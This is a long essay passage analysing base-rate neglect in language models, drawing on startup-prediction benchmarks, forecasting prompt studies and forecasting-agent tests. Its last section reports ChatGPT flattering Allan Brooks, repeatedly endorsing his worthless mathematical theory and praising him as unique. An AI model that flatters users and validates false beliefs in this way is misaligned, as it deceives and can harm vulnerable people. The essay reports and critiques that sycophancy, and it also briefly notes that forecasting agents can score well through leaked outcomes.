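| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17.2% | 59.0% | 2.1 | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 2.1 | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29.1% | 16.2% | 4.15 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 29.5% | 10.1% | 4.2 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 6.1 | 10.6% |
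| o3 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 7.0% | 7.4 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 53.7% | 4.3% | 11.7 | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59.1% | 3.0% | 14.6 | 22.1% |

The models differed a hundredfold in how many founders they picked, and those that picked fewer were right about a larger share of their picks. We would expect roughly this pattern if all nine models ranked founders about equally well but used different thresholds for predicting success.

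If a pick means "more likely than not to succeed", a well-calibrated judge should be right about at least half of its picks. Only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 met that standard. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked half the founders in a group where one in eleven succeeded, though it may have interpreted the task as finding anyone worth a second look. The paper doesn't print the prompt for this task, so it is unclear whether the models were given the 9% rate. Flash may have underweighted the rate, or it may have had to recall the rate itself and failed to.

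Seven of the ten authors work at Vela Research, and one of the paper's two contact addresses belongs to Vela Partners, an investment firm in San Francisco. The firm stands to gain if people believe software can pick founders. Researchers with ties to the firm have also published less favorable results, including the study of GPT-4o described below.

### From 9% to 1.9%

A precision of 29.1% sounds like a useful tip, but it applies only where 9% of founders succeed. To find the figure for the real market, one first recovers the likelihood ratio of being picked by GPT-4o:

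likelihood ratio = (0.291/0.709) ÷ (0.09/0.91) = 4.15

Multiplying the market's prior odds of 0.019/0.981 by the likelihood ratio of 4.15 gives odds of about 0.08, or a precision of 7.4%. Of every 1,000 founders, 19 succeed. GPT-4o picks 3 of them and 38 of the 981 who fail.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler method to convert in the other direction. To put human investors on the same chart as the models, they multiplied the investors' precision by 9/1.9. Leading venture capital firms, which are right 5.6% of the time in the real market, thus score 26.5% on the chart, whereas Bayes' rule gives 23.2%. The simple method can't be right in general, because it would give an investor with a real precision of 25% a score of 118%.

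The shortcut favours the human investors. GPT-4o's relative lead over the leading firms is small on the chart (29.1% to 26.5%) but larger at the real success rate of 1.9% (7.4% to 5.6%). According to the paper's limitations section, precision doesn't scale linearly and the ratios may not hold at the real rate.

Even the corrected comparison is rough. Investors can only choose among the deals they are offered, and their money and advice may help a company succeed. The correction also assumes that the benchmark's failures resemble those in the market. A company that sold for $50 million is neither a success nor a failure by the paper's definitions, and leaving out such middling cases probably makes the two groups easier to tell apart. DeepSeek-V3's 59.1% is based on only 42 picks, 24 of them correct, so recognising even a few founders would have raised it noticeably.

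### How much does the language model add?

A much simpler program does about as well as GPT-4o. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on the public half of VCBench. It had a precision of 25.1% and a recall of 23.5%. On the benchmark's combined score, which weights precision more than recall, it reached 24.6%, against 25.1% for GPT-4o. It runs on a laptop in under two minutes. Unlike the language models, though, it had the advantage of training on thousands of founders from the benchmark whose outcomes were given.

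The paper also says that the program is roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. That figure divides the program's precision of 25.1%, measured in a sample where 9% of founders succeed, by the market's success rate of 1.9%. The same correction as before gives the program a real-world precision of 6.2%, about 3.2 times the market rate. The comparison again uses the wrong reference class, but this time the people describing the program made the mistake.

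The random forest relied mainly on the ranking of the founder's university, earlier exits (companies the founder had sold or taken public), work at large organisations, and industry. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which had a language model write rules that a computer could check against VCBench data, found that founders with at least one earlier exit succeeded 3.05 times as often as founders overall. If the overall rate was 9%, choosing founders on that fact alone would give a success rate of about 7% in the real market, close to the figure for GPT-4o's picks. Founders with two or more exits succeeded 4.37 times as often as founders overall, or about 11% of the time in the real market under the same assumption.

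### When a model picks almost everyone

In *SSFF*, Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024) gave GPT-4o information about the founders of 50 startups, ten of which had succeeded, and a description of each company in under 100 words. GPT-4o predicted success for 47 of the 50, including all ten that had succeeded, so its precision was 21.28%. Its overall accuracy was 26%, while rejecting every startup would have been 80% accurate. *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)*, a later version, also reports that models over-predict success when asked directly, using data with a 10% success rate.

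On VCBench, GPT-4o picked only 5% of founders. Differences between the founders may explain part of the gap between 5% and 94%, but the gap is too big for them to explain all of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model trusted founders' claims too much. VCBench profiles contain no sales pitch, which fits this explanation, but the instructions probably differed too. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's optimism about startups varies, so an investor can't measure it once and then correct for it.

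Wang and colleagues built a system meant to correct the problem. Separate agents assess the market, the product and the founders, and a chief analyst combines their reports. The chief analyst's prompt warns that few startups succeed. The best version still recommended 33 of the 50 startups, and nine of those recommendations were correct. Across all 50, half of its judgments were correct.

The system's own statistics may have encouraged base-rate neglect. To learn which founders do well, the researchers had GPT-4 sort about 2,000 founders, half from successful companies and half from unsuccessful ones, into five levels. At the top level, 93 of 101 (92%) had succeeded, and the prompt for one of the system's decisions describes such founders as very likely to succeed. But the base rate in this sample was 50%. The figures imply a likelihood ratio of 11.6, so at a base rate of 1.9%, about 18%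 of top-level founders would succeed.

The same correction makes the levels look more informative. Wang and colleagues report that top-level founders are 3.79 times as likely to succeed as bottom-level founders. At the real base rate, the two groups' chances would be about 18% and 0.6%, a ratio of 30. When half the cases succeed, no group can exceed twice the average success rate, so the ratio understates the gap between the best and worst groups.

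### Ranking founders well and overstating their chances

Suppose a model reads three founders' profiles correctly but assumes that half of all founders succeed, and gives the three chances of 80%, 60% and 40%. With the market's actual success rate of 1.9%, those chances would be 7.2%, 2.8% and 1.3%. The model's estimates are much too high, but they rank the founders in the right order.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well models rank projects, which leaves open whether they neglect base rates. A judge can decide which of two projects will raise more money without any idea of how many projects succeed. The study used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the outcomes. Models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The best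 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. The human forecasters included 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

The opposite combination also occurs. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. In 0.78% of cases, the company raised a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. The prompt gave three Gemini models this rate and 11 facts about each launch, such as the number of votes and comments. Their average estimates were 0.5%, 0.5% and 1.3%, so they were about right overall.

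But the Gemini models ranked the launches worse than logistic regression, a basic statistical method, with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 to 0.73 compared with 0.83. On average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the best Gemini model scored 0.034 and the regression scored 0.044. The test included only 53 funded launches, so this second gap could be due to chance.

Of these studies, *PHBench* comes closest to testing a stated base rate alongside details of real companies. The models clearly didn't start from even odds. However, *PHBench* had no run without the stated rate, so we can't tell how much it helped, and the models saw a table of vote counts, which is much less persuasive than a founder's story. We also can't learn much about individual estimates from the average, since a model that answered 0.78% every time would have a perfect average and be useless for choosing companies.

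### What OptimismBench measures

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 16 models without using real outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about business, exams, health habits and similar matters. In one, a clothing shop is thinking of selling online, and the owner knows a little about social media but has never run an online store. The model estimates the probability that the online shop becomes profitable and, in a separate prompt, the probability that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%. The benchmark's measure is:

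skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, with skews from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

These names are misleading, because the formula treats the two answers alike. A model that says 60% for success and 60% for failure has a skew of 20, although it favours neither. One that says 95% for success and 5% for failure has a skew of 0, however absurd the 95% may be. For six of the models, the paper also gives the average of each answer:

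| Model | Average chance of the good outcome | Average chance of the bad outcome | Skew | Benchmark's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | Optimistic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | Optimistic |
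| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated the bad outcome as more likely on average. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even leaned further towards failure than Sonnet did. Most of these models tend to give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this in GPT-5.4-mini and call it joint inflation, but they keep the "optimistic" label. Because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say how many of these ventures would really succeed, so the benchmark can't show that any model overestimates success.

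The finding still matters for due diligence because an investor who asks only whether a company will succeed gets a higher estimate of its chances. GPT-5.4-mini's average answer implies a 57% chance of success when the question is about success, and 44% when it is about failure.

Adding one sentence of story to a scenario had a larger effect. The sentence could be favourable, for example that a startup has kept several customers through more than one contract, or unfavourable, for example that its costs are growing almost as fast as its revenue. Estimates differed between the two versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet 4.6, the only models tested here.

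Such sentences are evidence, so the estimates should move. Near the middle of the scale, a shift of this size multiplies the odds by between two and three, which isn't obviously too much. When success is rare, the same evidence should move the estimate by far fewer points. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises a 1.9% chance to only 4.6%. A model that added 20 points to 1.9% because of one sentence would be multiplying the odds by more than 14. Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with plausible answers between 20% and 80%, so their results don't show how models judge very unlikely outcomes.

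The models also did not reliably distinguish stronger evidence from weaker. In a separate test, five models were given increasingly strong evidence, so their estimates should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, the estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons.

### Does stating the base rate remove the bias?

Cho and Koshiyama report that the skew disappeared when the prompt stated the base rate. On 15 such questions, every model gave the stated figure, and its two answers added up to 100%. They conclude that the skew arises when a model has to construct a probability rather than retrieve one.

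The questions were too easy to support much more than that. Some were about dice and cards. One about venture capital gave a 10% investment rate, and the right answer was 10%. The prompt included nothing about the particular company, so the model only had to repeat the figure. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects and GPT-4o in the Jason test could also repeat a base rate, but both neglected it when given a vivid description. A model could get all 15 questions right and still have a prior weight close to zero when it reads a pitch.

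A fair test would combine the two halves of the benchmark by keeping a founder's story fixed and changing the stated success rate from, say, 2% to 20%. A model that follows Bayes' rule would give odds of success about 12 times higher in the second case. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on startups.

Telling a model to be less optimistic is a poor substitute for telling it how many ventures fail. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. If the right answer is 2%, that reduction hardly helps.

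### Base models and chat models

Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, changes the skew. They compared eleven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their chat versions.

| Family | Pairs | Change in skew from base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 points |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 points |
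| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 points |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 points |

Post-training clearly shifted results in opposite directions in different model families. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. The changes weren't always improvements. The smallest Qwen3 model moved further from consistency, from −12.4 to −21.4. Some base models also had trouble with the required format. Only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were usable, and about 60% of those from the two largest Llama base models.

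The abstract goes further and claims that making a model more helpful also skews the probabilities it gives. The eleven pairs show that post-training changes how far the sum of two complementary answers is from 100%, but not that it makes models expect more success. They also can't test Li and Rui's conjecture that preference training causes base-rate neglect, because the scenarios contain no base rates. An investor can't infer a model's bias from how its developer trained it, and has to test the model on the task it will be used for.

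### A procedure for due diligence

The evidence supports using a model to compare companies and collect arguments, while taking the base rate from records. Researchers have tested some of the following steps, but not the whole sequence.

1. **Define success and find its base rate before reading the pitch.** The chance of a $500 million outcome and the chance of a Series A within 18 months are different numbers, and each needs its own reference class. Conditions matter too: among Product Hunt launches, the Series A rate was 1.29% for 2020 and 0.50% for 2022. An investor's own past deals may be the best source if there are enough of them. No study has tested whether doing this first improves investment decisions.

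2. **Narrow the class only with facts whose effect someone has measured.** An earlier exit is one, since the rules tested on VCBench give its effect. The exit should then not count again as evidence in the founder's favour.

3. **Ask the model to compare companies in pairs, in both orders.** This has the best support of any step, from the Kickstarter tournament, though that covered only 30 projects and measured money raised within weeks, not whether a business survived. Including a few past companies with known outcomes would show roughly where a new one belongs. That addition is untested.

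4. **Ask for the case against as well as the case for.** Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), in *DIALECTIC*, built a system that gathers facts about a startup, writes arguments on both sides and refines them in a simulated debate. In a test on past opportunities from five venture capital funds, *DIALECTIC* matched the precision of human investors. Some of its authors work at two venture capital firms, and the result is for the whole system, so the value of the debate alone is uncertain.

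5. **Check the pitch's statistics in a separate conversation.** Pradhan and Goley's results with impossible numbers point to this step, but nobody has tested whether it improves the final estimate.

6. **Calculate the probability explicitly.** State the base rate, ask how much more common the remaining evidence is among companies that succeed than among those that fail, and multiply the odds. Asking GPT-4o to compute its answer largely cured its neglect in the Jason test, but nobody has tried this on startups. The likelihood ratio is the weak point. One should be suspicious of any figure much above 12, roughly the ratio for the top level of founders in the study by Wang and colleagues.

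7. **Ask about failure too.** If the chances of success and failure don't add up to 100%, the midpoint between the first answer and 100 minus the second is a reasonable compromise. It makes the answers consistent, though both may still be far from the true rate.

8. **Decide by the payoff, not by whether success is likely.** If a success returns 20 times the investment and a failure returns nothing, the investment breaks even at a 5% chance. A company with a 7.4% chance is then worth backing even though it will probably fail, and one with a 1.9% chance isn't. A model that answers only "invest" or "hold" hides this difference, so the investor should ask for the probability.

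9. **Record every estimate, including those for companies one turns down.** A $500 million outcome can take eight years or more, but a Series A gives an earlier check. The simplest warning sign needs no outcomes at all: if the model recommends half of all applicants in a field where 2% succeed, its recommendations can't mean that success is likely.

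## Forecasting questions: does asking for the base rate help?

Researchers can score a forecast about an election or an interest rate within weeks, while an investor may wait eight years to learn whether a startup succeeded. Forecasting questions are therefore a good way to test the simplest remedy for base-rate neglect, which is to tell the model to think about the base rate before it answers.

### The outside view and the inside view

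Forecasters who take the outside view start with the base rate, which is how often similar events happen, and then consider the details of the case. Those who take the inside view reason from the details, such as who wants the event to happen and what could prevent it.

In an invented example, a reader who follows the news estimates the chance that a country's finance minister will leave office in the next two months. A newspaper has reported that she hid gifts she had received from a bank, members of her own party have called on her to resign, and the prime minister needs their votes. Taking the inside view, which means judging from the details of the case, the reader might say 60%.

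For the outside view, suppose 12 finance ministers have left office in the past 24 years. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, give their forecasting models a formula for turning such counts into a probability:

probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−kt/n)

Here k is the number of past events, n is the number of years they span, and t is the time left in years. Two months is a sixth of a year, so kt/n is 0.083 and the probability is 8%. With a week left it would be 1%. The formula assumes that ministers are equally likely to leave at any time. It also gives 0% for anything that hasn't happened before, which is too low.

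A forecaster needs both the base rate and the details of the case. Suppose members of a minister's own party publicly demand a resignation in 40% of the two-month periods that end with the minister leaving, and in 5% of the others. Such a demand has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises the probability that the minister leaves from the base rate of 8% to 41%. The reader's estimate of 60% was too high, but the base rate alone was much too low.

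News makes it especially easy to count the same evidence more than once. If ten newspapers report the same demand for a resignation, the forecaster still has only one piece of evidence. Counting the demand just twice would raise the probability from 41% to 85%.

### Testing 38 prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, June 2025) reports the most direct test of whether asking for the base rate helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were given 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year and whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than on 8 December.

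The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of 37 other prompts added or changed an instruction. The researchers measured the change in the Brier score. Lower scores are better, so a negative number means an improvement. The table gives the changes for nine of the prompts.

| Instruction | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Corrected p-value, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
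| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 | 0.022 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 | 0.036 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 0.086 |
| State a general principle first | −0.011 | −0.015 | 0.036 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −0.011 | 0.113 |
| Combine several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 0.233 |
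| Consider a similar past event | −0.002 | −0.007 | 0.428 |
| Start from a prior and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 | 0.036 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 | +0.028 | 0.010 |

The researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests, because with 37 comparisons about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no prompt had any effect. In their main analysis, no prompt improved the forecasts significantly after this correction, and the last two prompts in the table made them significantly worse. Both prompts that asked for a frequency helped significantly in the simpler analysis, but that analysis treats the four models' answers to the same question as independent, which makes false positives more likely.

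The main analysis is probably less discouraging than it looks. Schoenegger and colleagues give a corrected p-value of 0.774 for both frequency prompts, but they appear to have applied the correction twice. The values they list as uncorrected, 0.128 and 0.253, are what a single correction gives. The truly uncorrected values, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are about 0.01 and 0.04. Neither prompt's effect is statistically significant after one correction, but the evidence leans towards a small benefit.

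An improvement of 0.014 isn't trivial. By the formula used for replication forecasts, it equals the gain from removing an error of 12 percentage points in the average forecast. But the base rate may not explain the improvement. Asking the models to reason step by step helped as much as asking for the historical frequency, and so did asking for a general principle. Repeating the question also seemed to help a little. The control prompt encouraged the models to answer at once, so any instruction that made them write something first may have improved the result.

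The two frequency prompts also lowered the average forecast, from 45% to 43%. If the true share of "yes" answers was below 43%, this drop would improve the score even if the models understood the individual questions no better.

### Why did Bayesian reasoning make things worse?

The harmful Bayesian prompt told the models to start with a prior based on historical data or general knowledge, then produce a new posterior for each piece of information. GPT-4o was one of four models that did worse, on average, with this prompt, even though a similar instruction to compute a posterior largely stopped it from neglecting the base rate in the Jason test.

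The results most likely differ because the Jason prompt supplied both the base rate and the evidence, while the forecasting prompts contained a question and no news. The models therefore had to recall or invent both the prior and the information to update on. Schoenegger and colleagues similarly suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning that way.

The spread of the forecasts fits this explanation. The standard deviation was 18.5 percentage points with the control prompt and 25.0 with the Bayesian one, so the variance rose by 0.028. If the extra variation were unrelated to the outcomes, it would worsen the Brier score by 0.028, and the score actually worsened by between 0.025 and 0.030. The models seem to have moved further from 50% for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. Asking for the historical frequency also spread the forecasts out, by a smaller amount,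 but the score improved.

A follow-up tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts improved the forecasts significantly. Combining the two frequency prompts gave a gain of only 0.004, less than either had given alone, and combining the historical-frequency prompt with step-by-step reasoning gave no gain. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters made the forecasts significantly worse. The model had to estimate the odds, estimate them again assuming each of two or three related statements was true, and then give an overall judgment.

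These results come from 2024 models, and the set of questions may understate the value of base rates. For questions about whether a temperature or share price will be higher in a week, the base rate is near 50%, and the models already gave answers close to that with the control prompt. The question about Crimea is a better test, because territory rarely changes hands in any given three weeks. An experiment limited to rare events might show a larger benefit.

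The study also didn't compare the frequencies the models gave with actual frequencies, so the prompts may sometimes have led the models to start from a wrong figure.

### The outside view in forecasting agents

A forecasting agent is a language model that can search for news, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability. *Forecast-Dojo*, published in September 2026, is a test environment for such agents. It contains 1,568 past events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, and 18.8 million news articles. The agent forecasts each event as of several past dates, and for each forecast it can search only articles dated up to that point.

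The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* contain both views. The model must first read exactly what would settle the question, then find the base rate for a suitable reference class and anchor its first estimate there. The stated purpose is to keep a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating, which is close to Kahneman and Tversky's account of neglect. The model then gathers evidence, considers reasons for and against each outcome, and moves away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

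Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events. The table shows five of the models, the market's prices, and a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all outcomes, so an answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25.

| Forecaster | No research | With research | With research and notes from earlier dates |
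|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.696 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market prices | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The prompt included the outside-view instruction under all three conditions, so the comparison measures the value of research and notes, not of the instruction. Without research, four of the 12 models did worse than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, even though the prompt told them to start from a base rate, which shows how little the instruction can achieve by itself. But most of the events had several possible outcomes, and a general frequency is of little use in predicting which of eight candidates will win unless the model knows something about them.

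The choice of events may also have made base rates look less useful than they are. The researchers left out events whose prices hardly moved and events where the market price had made the actual outcome look nearly certain. This was sensible, since such events show little about how forecasts should change, but it removed many cases in which everyone expected nothing to happen and nothing did. As with the radiology quizzes, a rate from ordinary life may be wrong for cases chosen for being interesting.

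In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*ALPHABET*) trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to forecast in this environment, rewarding it for better Brier scores on 1,028 past events. Its Brier score on the 230 test events improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Their system, AlphaBet, uses the same outside-view instruction, but again they didn't test the instruction separately. Their experiments varied the number of forecast dates, the way they calculated rewards, and the evidence.

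In one of these experiments, the researchers gave AlphaBet and the untrained model identical sets of articles, and AlphaBet's forecasts scored about 0.06 better. When neither model was given any articles, AlphaBet still scored 0.035 better. Without articles, a model can improve only by using its general knowledge better or by being less overconfident, so training may have taught AlphaBet better base rates or just made it more cautious.

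AlphaBet also beat BLF, a method that has the model keep a written record of its beliefs, including a base rate as an anchor. With the same underlying model, BLF scored 0.671, an improvement on the untrained model's 0.731. But BLF also averages four forecasts, which usually helps, so we can't credit the improvement to the anchor.

A direct test would be easy because *Forecast-Dojo* can replay the same events repeatedly. A researcher could delete the outside-view instruction, rerun the same models and compare the scores. They could also record the base rate each agent writes down and measure how much the final forecast moves when that figure changes.

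### How bots compare with professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between bots built on language models and people with strong forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the most recent comparison, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

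Individual professionals still have an edge over bots. When Wilson ranked each person and bot individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their forecasts for this benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the questions they and the models answered.

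### Do bots expect too much change?

In most months, a given government doesn't fall and a given company doesn't go bankrupt. A forecaster who reads a lot of dramatic news may expect such events too often, which would be a form of base-rate neglect. Metaculus tries to prevent this in its own bots with a prompt it has published for yes-or-no questions. The model must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

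This is a rough substitute for a base rate. It needs no data, but it treats a minister in trouble the same as a minister in favour, and it doesn't help when there is no clear status quo, as with the number of cars a company will deliver. The tournament results don't show whether it works, because Metaculus gives all its own bots much the same prompt, and none of them was among the ten bots in the spring 2026 team.

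In the spring results, the professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the 99 questions, but the average gap was small because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern could arise if the professionals gave more weight to the status quo, since they would gain a little each time nothing happened and lose a lot when something did. It could also arise if the bots were simply less confident than the professionals. Scoring the questions on which the status quo held separately from the others would not be enough to distinguish these explanations, because less confident bots would also lose on the first group and gain on the second. Distinguishing them would also require comparing the bots' average probability of change with how often change occurred.

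### Other ways to get a good score

An agent can forecast well without using a reference class, most obviously by finding the right news. For example, if it reads that a minister has already written her resignation letter, it doesn't need to know how often ministers resign. In *Forecast-Dojo*, research improved every model's score. The average score with research also improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while the average without research stayed at about 0.77. The gains came mostly at dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared.

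Market prices are another source. A price already combines the base rate with whatever the traders know, so an agent that copies it will appear to have used both. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* did worse than the market, so copying would have improved their scores. *Forecast-Dojo* kept prices out of the prompts, but news articles sometimes quote betting odds, and an agent with live web access can look up the price.

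The agent may also see the outcome it is asked to forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways, which makes tests on past events hard to trust. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search tool may return an article that its publisher updated later but left under the original date. Ye and colleagues chose events that began after the models' training data ended or, where that date was unknown, after the models were released. They also used another model to check a sample of the articles for each event for leaked outcomes. These checks reduce the risk, but 28% of the articles in their collection carry the date of a revision, and 13% carry only the date a web crawler found them.

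The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects settled questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" Nobody can settle such a question as "no" before 2030, so all the collected questions have the answer "yes". A model that noticed this would score perfectly, while one that used the correct historical frequency would do badly. The test depends on the base rate among settled questions, which doesn't help in real forecasting because those questions are still open.

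Contests on future events, such as those at Metaculus, prevent most leaks, but they don't show how a bot reached its forecasts. Finding that out would take an experiment like the Jason test.

### Forecasting with a model's help

The evidence doesn't support any special wording. Asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur takes little effort and may help slightly. The answer also shows the user what base rate the model assumed. If the answer is 30 in 100, the user can ask which cases that figure refers to and look for a list of them.

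As in the earlier cases, the base rate should come from a separate conversation or, better, from records. Two or three reference classes are better than one, because comparing them shows which fact matters most. For example, if finance ministers leave in 8% of two-month periods and ministers under attack from their own party leave in 41%, the forecaster can concentrate on checking whether the attacks are real and serious. The base rate should also cover only the time left before the deadline. People and models can easily forget to lower a forecast as the deadline approaches and nothing happens.

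After that, the model needs recent news, since research improved forecasts in *Forecast-Dojo* far more than any prompt did in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. One can ask it to group the articles by the fact they report, so that ten versions of one story count once. An explicit calculation makes sense when there are real numbers to put into it. Without them, asking for a series of Bayesian updates is likely to make the forecast more extreme but no better. As with startups, it is also worth asking for the chance that the event won't happen, because the answers in *OptimismBench* were inconsistent.

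If there is a market on the question, its price is probably a better forecast than the model's, but it is best to look at the price last, because a forecaster who sees it first will find it hard to judge independently. If the price and the model's forecast are far apart, the forecaster should ask what the traders might know, since betting against them is only sometimes justified.

Combining a few good forecasts also helps, up to a point. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08. These results suggest that someone forecasting at home could take the median answer from only a few strong models.

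Anyone who forecasts regularly would benefit from recording both the base rate and the final forecast for each question. After 50 or 100 questions, comparing their Brier scores shows whether using the details of each case improved on the base rate. If the base rates score better, the forecaster and the model have been giving those details too much weight.

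## Users who believe they have made a discovery

People who forecast often can learn from the results how much to trust their forecasts. People who think they have made a scientific discovery usually have just one claim, no track record, and a strong wish for the claim to be true. Many of them now ask a chatbot whether they are right, often the same chatbot that helped them develop the idea.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

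In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, watched a video about pi with his son and then asked ChatGPT about it. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was telling him that he had "pierced the veil" (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). Over the following days it helped him build "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers acquire new properties over time. It then told him that the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words and took 300 hours.

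Brooks kept having doubts. According to Futurism's summary of a New York Times investigation, he asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times in 21 days, and it consistently told him he was onto something groundbreaking. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". That answer addressed Brooks's sanity rather than his theory, which could be worthless even if he was sane.

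Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice. The first time he asked a leading question, and Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. This is true, but it leaves out how unlikely the theory was to be viable. Near the end he opened a new chat, described the theory as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". Brooks spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, and then accepted that none of it was real. He has since sued OpenAI.

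*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes a group of similar conversations in which the AI validated users' supposed breakthroughs for roughly 15 to 60 exchanges and rarely challenged them. Some of these users came to believe they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In the logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

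### Neglect or sycophancy?

The evidence for sycophancy in the Brooks case is strong. About a week before his conversation began, OpenAI had promised to fix an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of them and praised him as unique in 91%. It stopped supporting the theory only after Brooks had turned against it, although by then he had also shown ChatGPT Gemini's arguments.

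Other parts of the conversation look more like base-rate neglect. When Brooks pointed out that he hadn't graduated from high school, he was in effect placing himself in a reference class of untrained people who think they have overturned mathematics. ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either, but one famous exception doesn't show how often such people are right.

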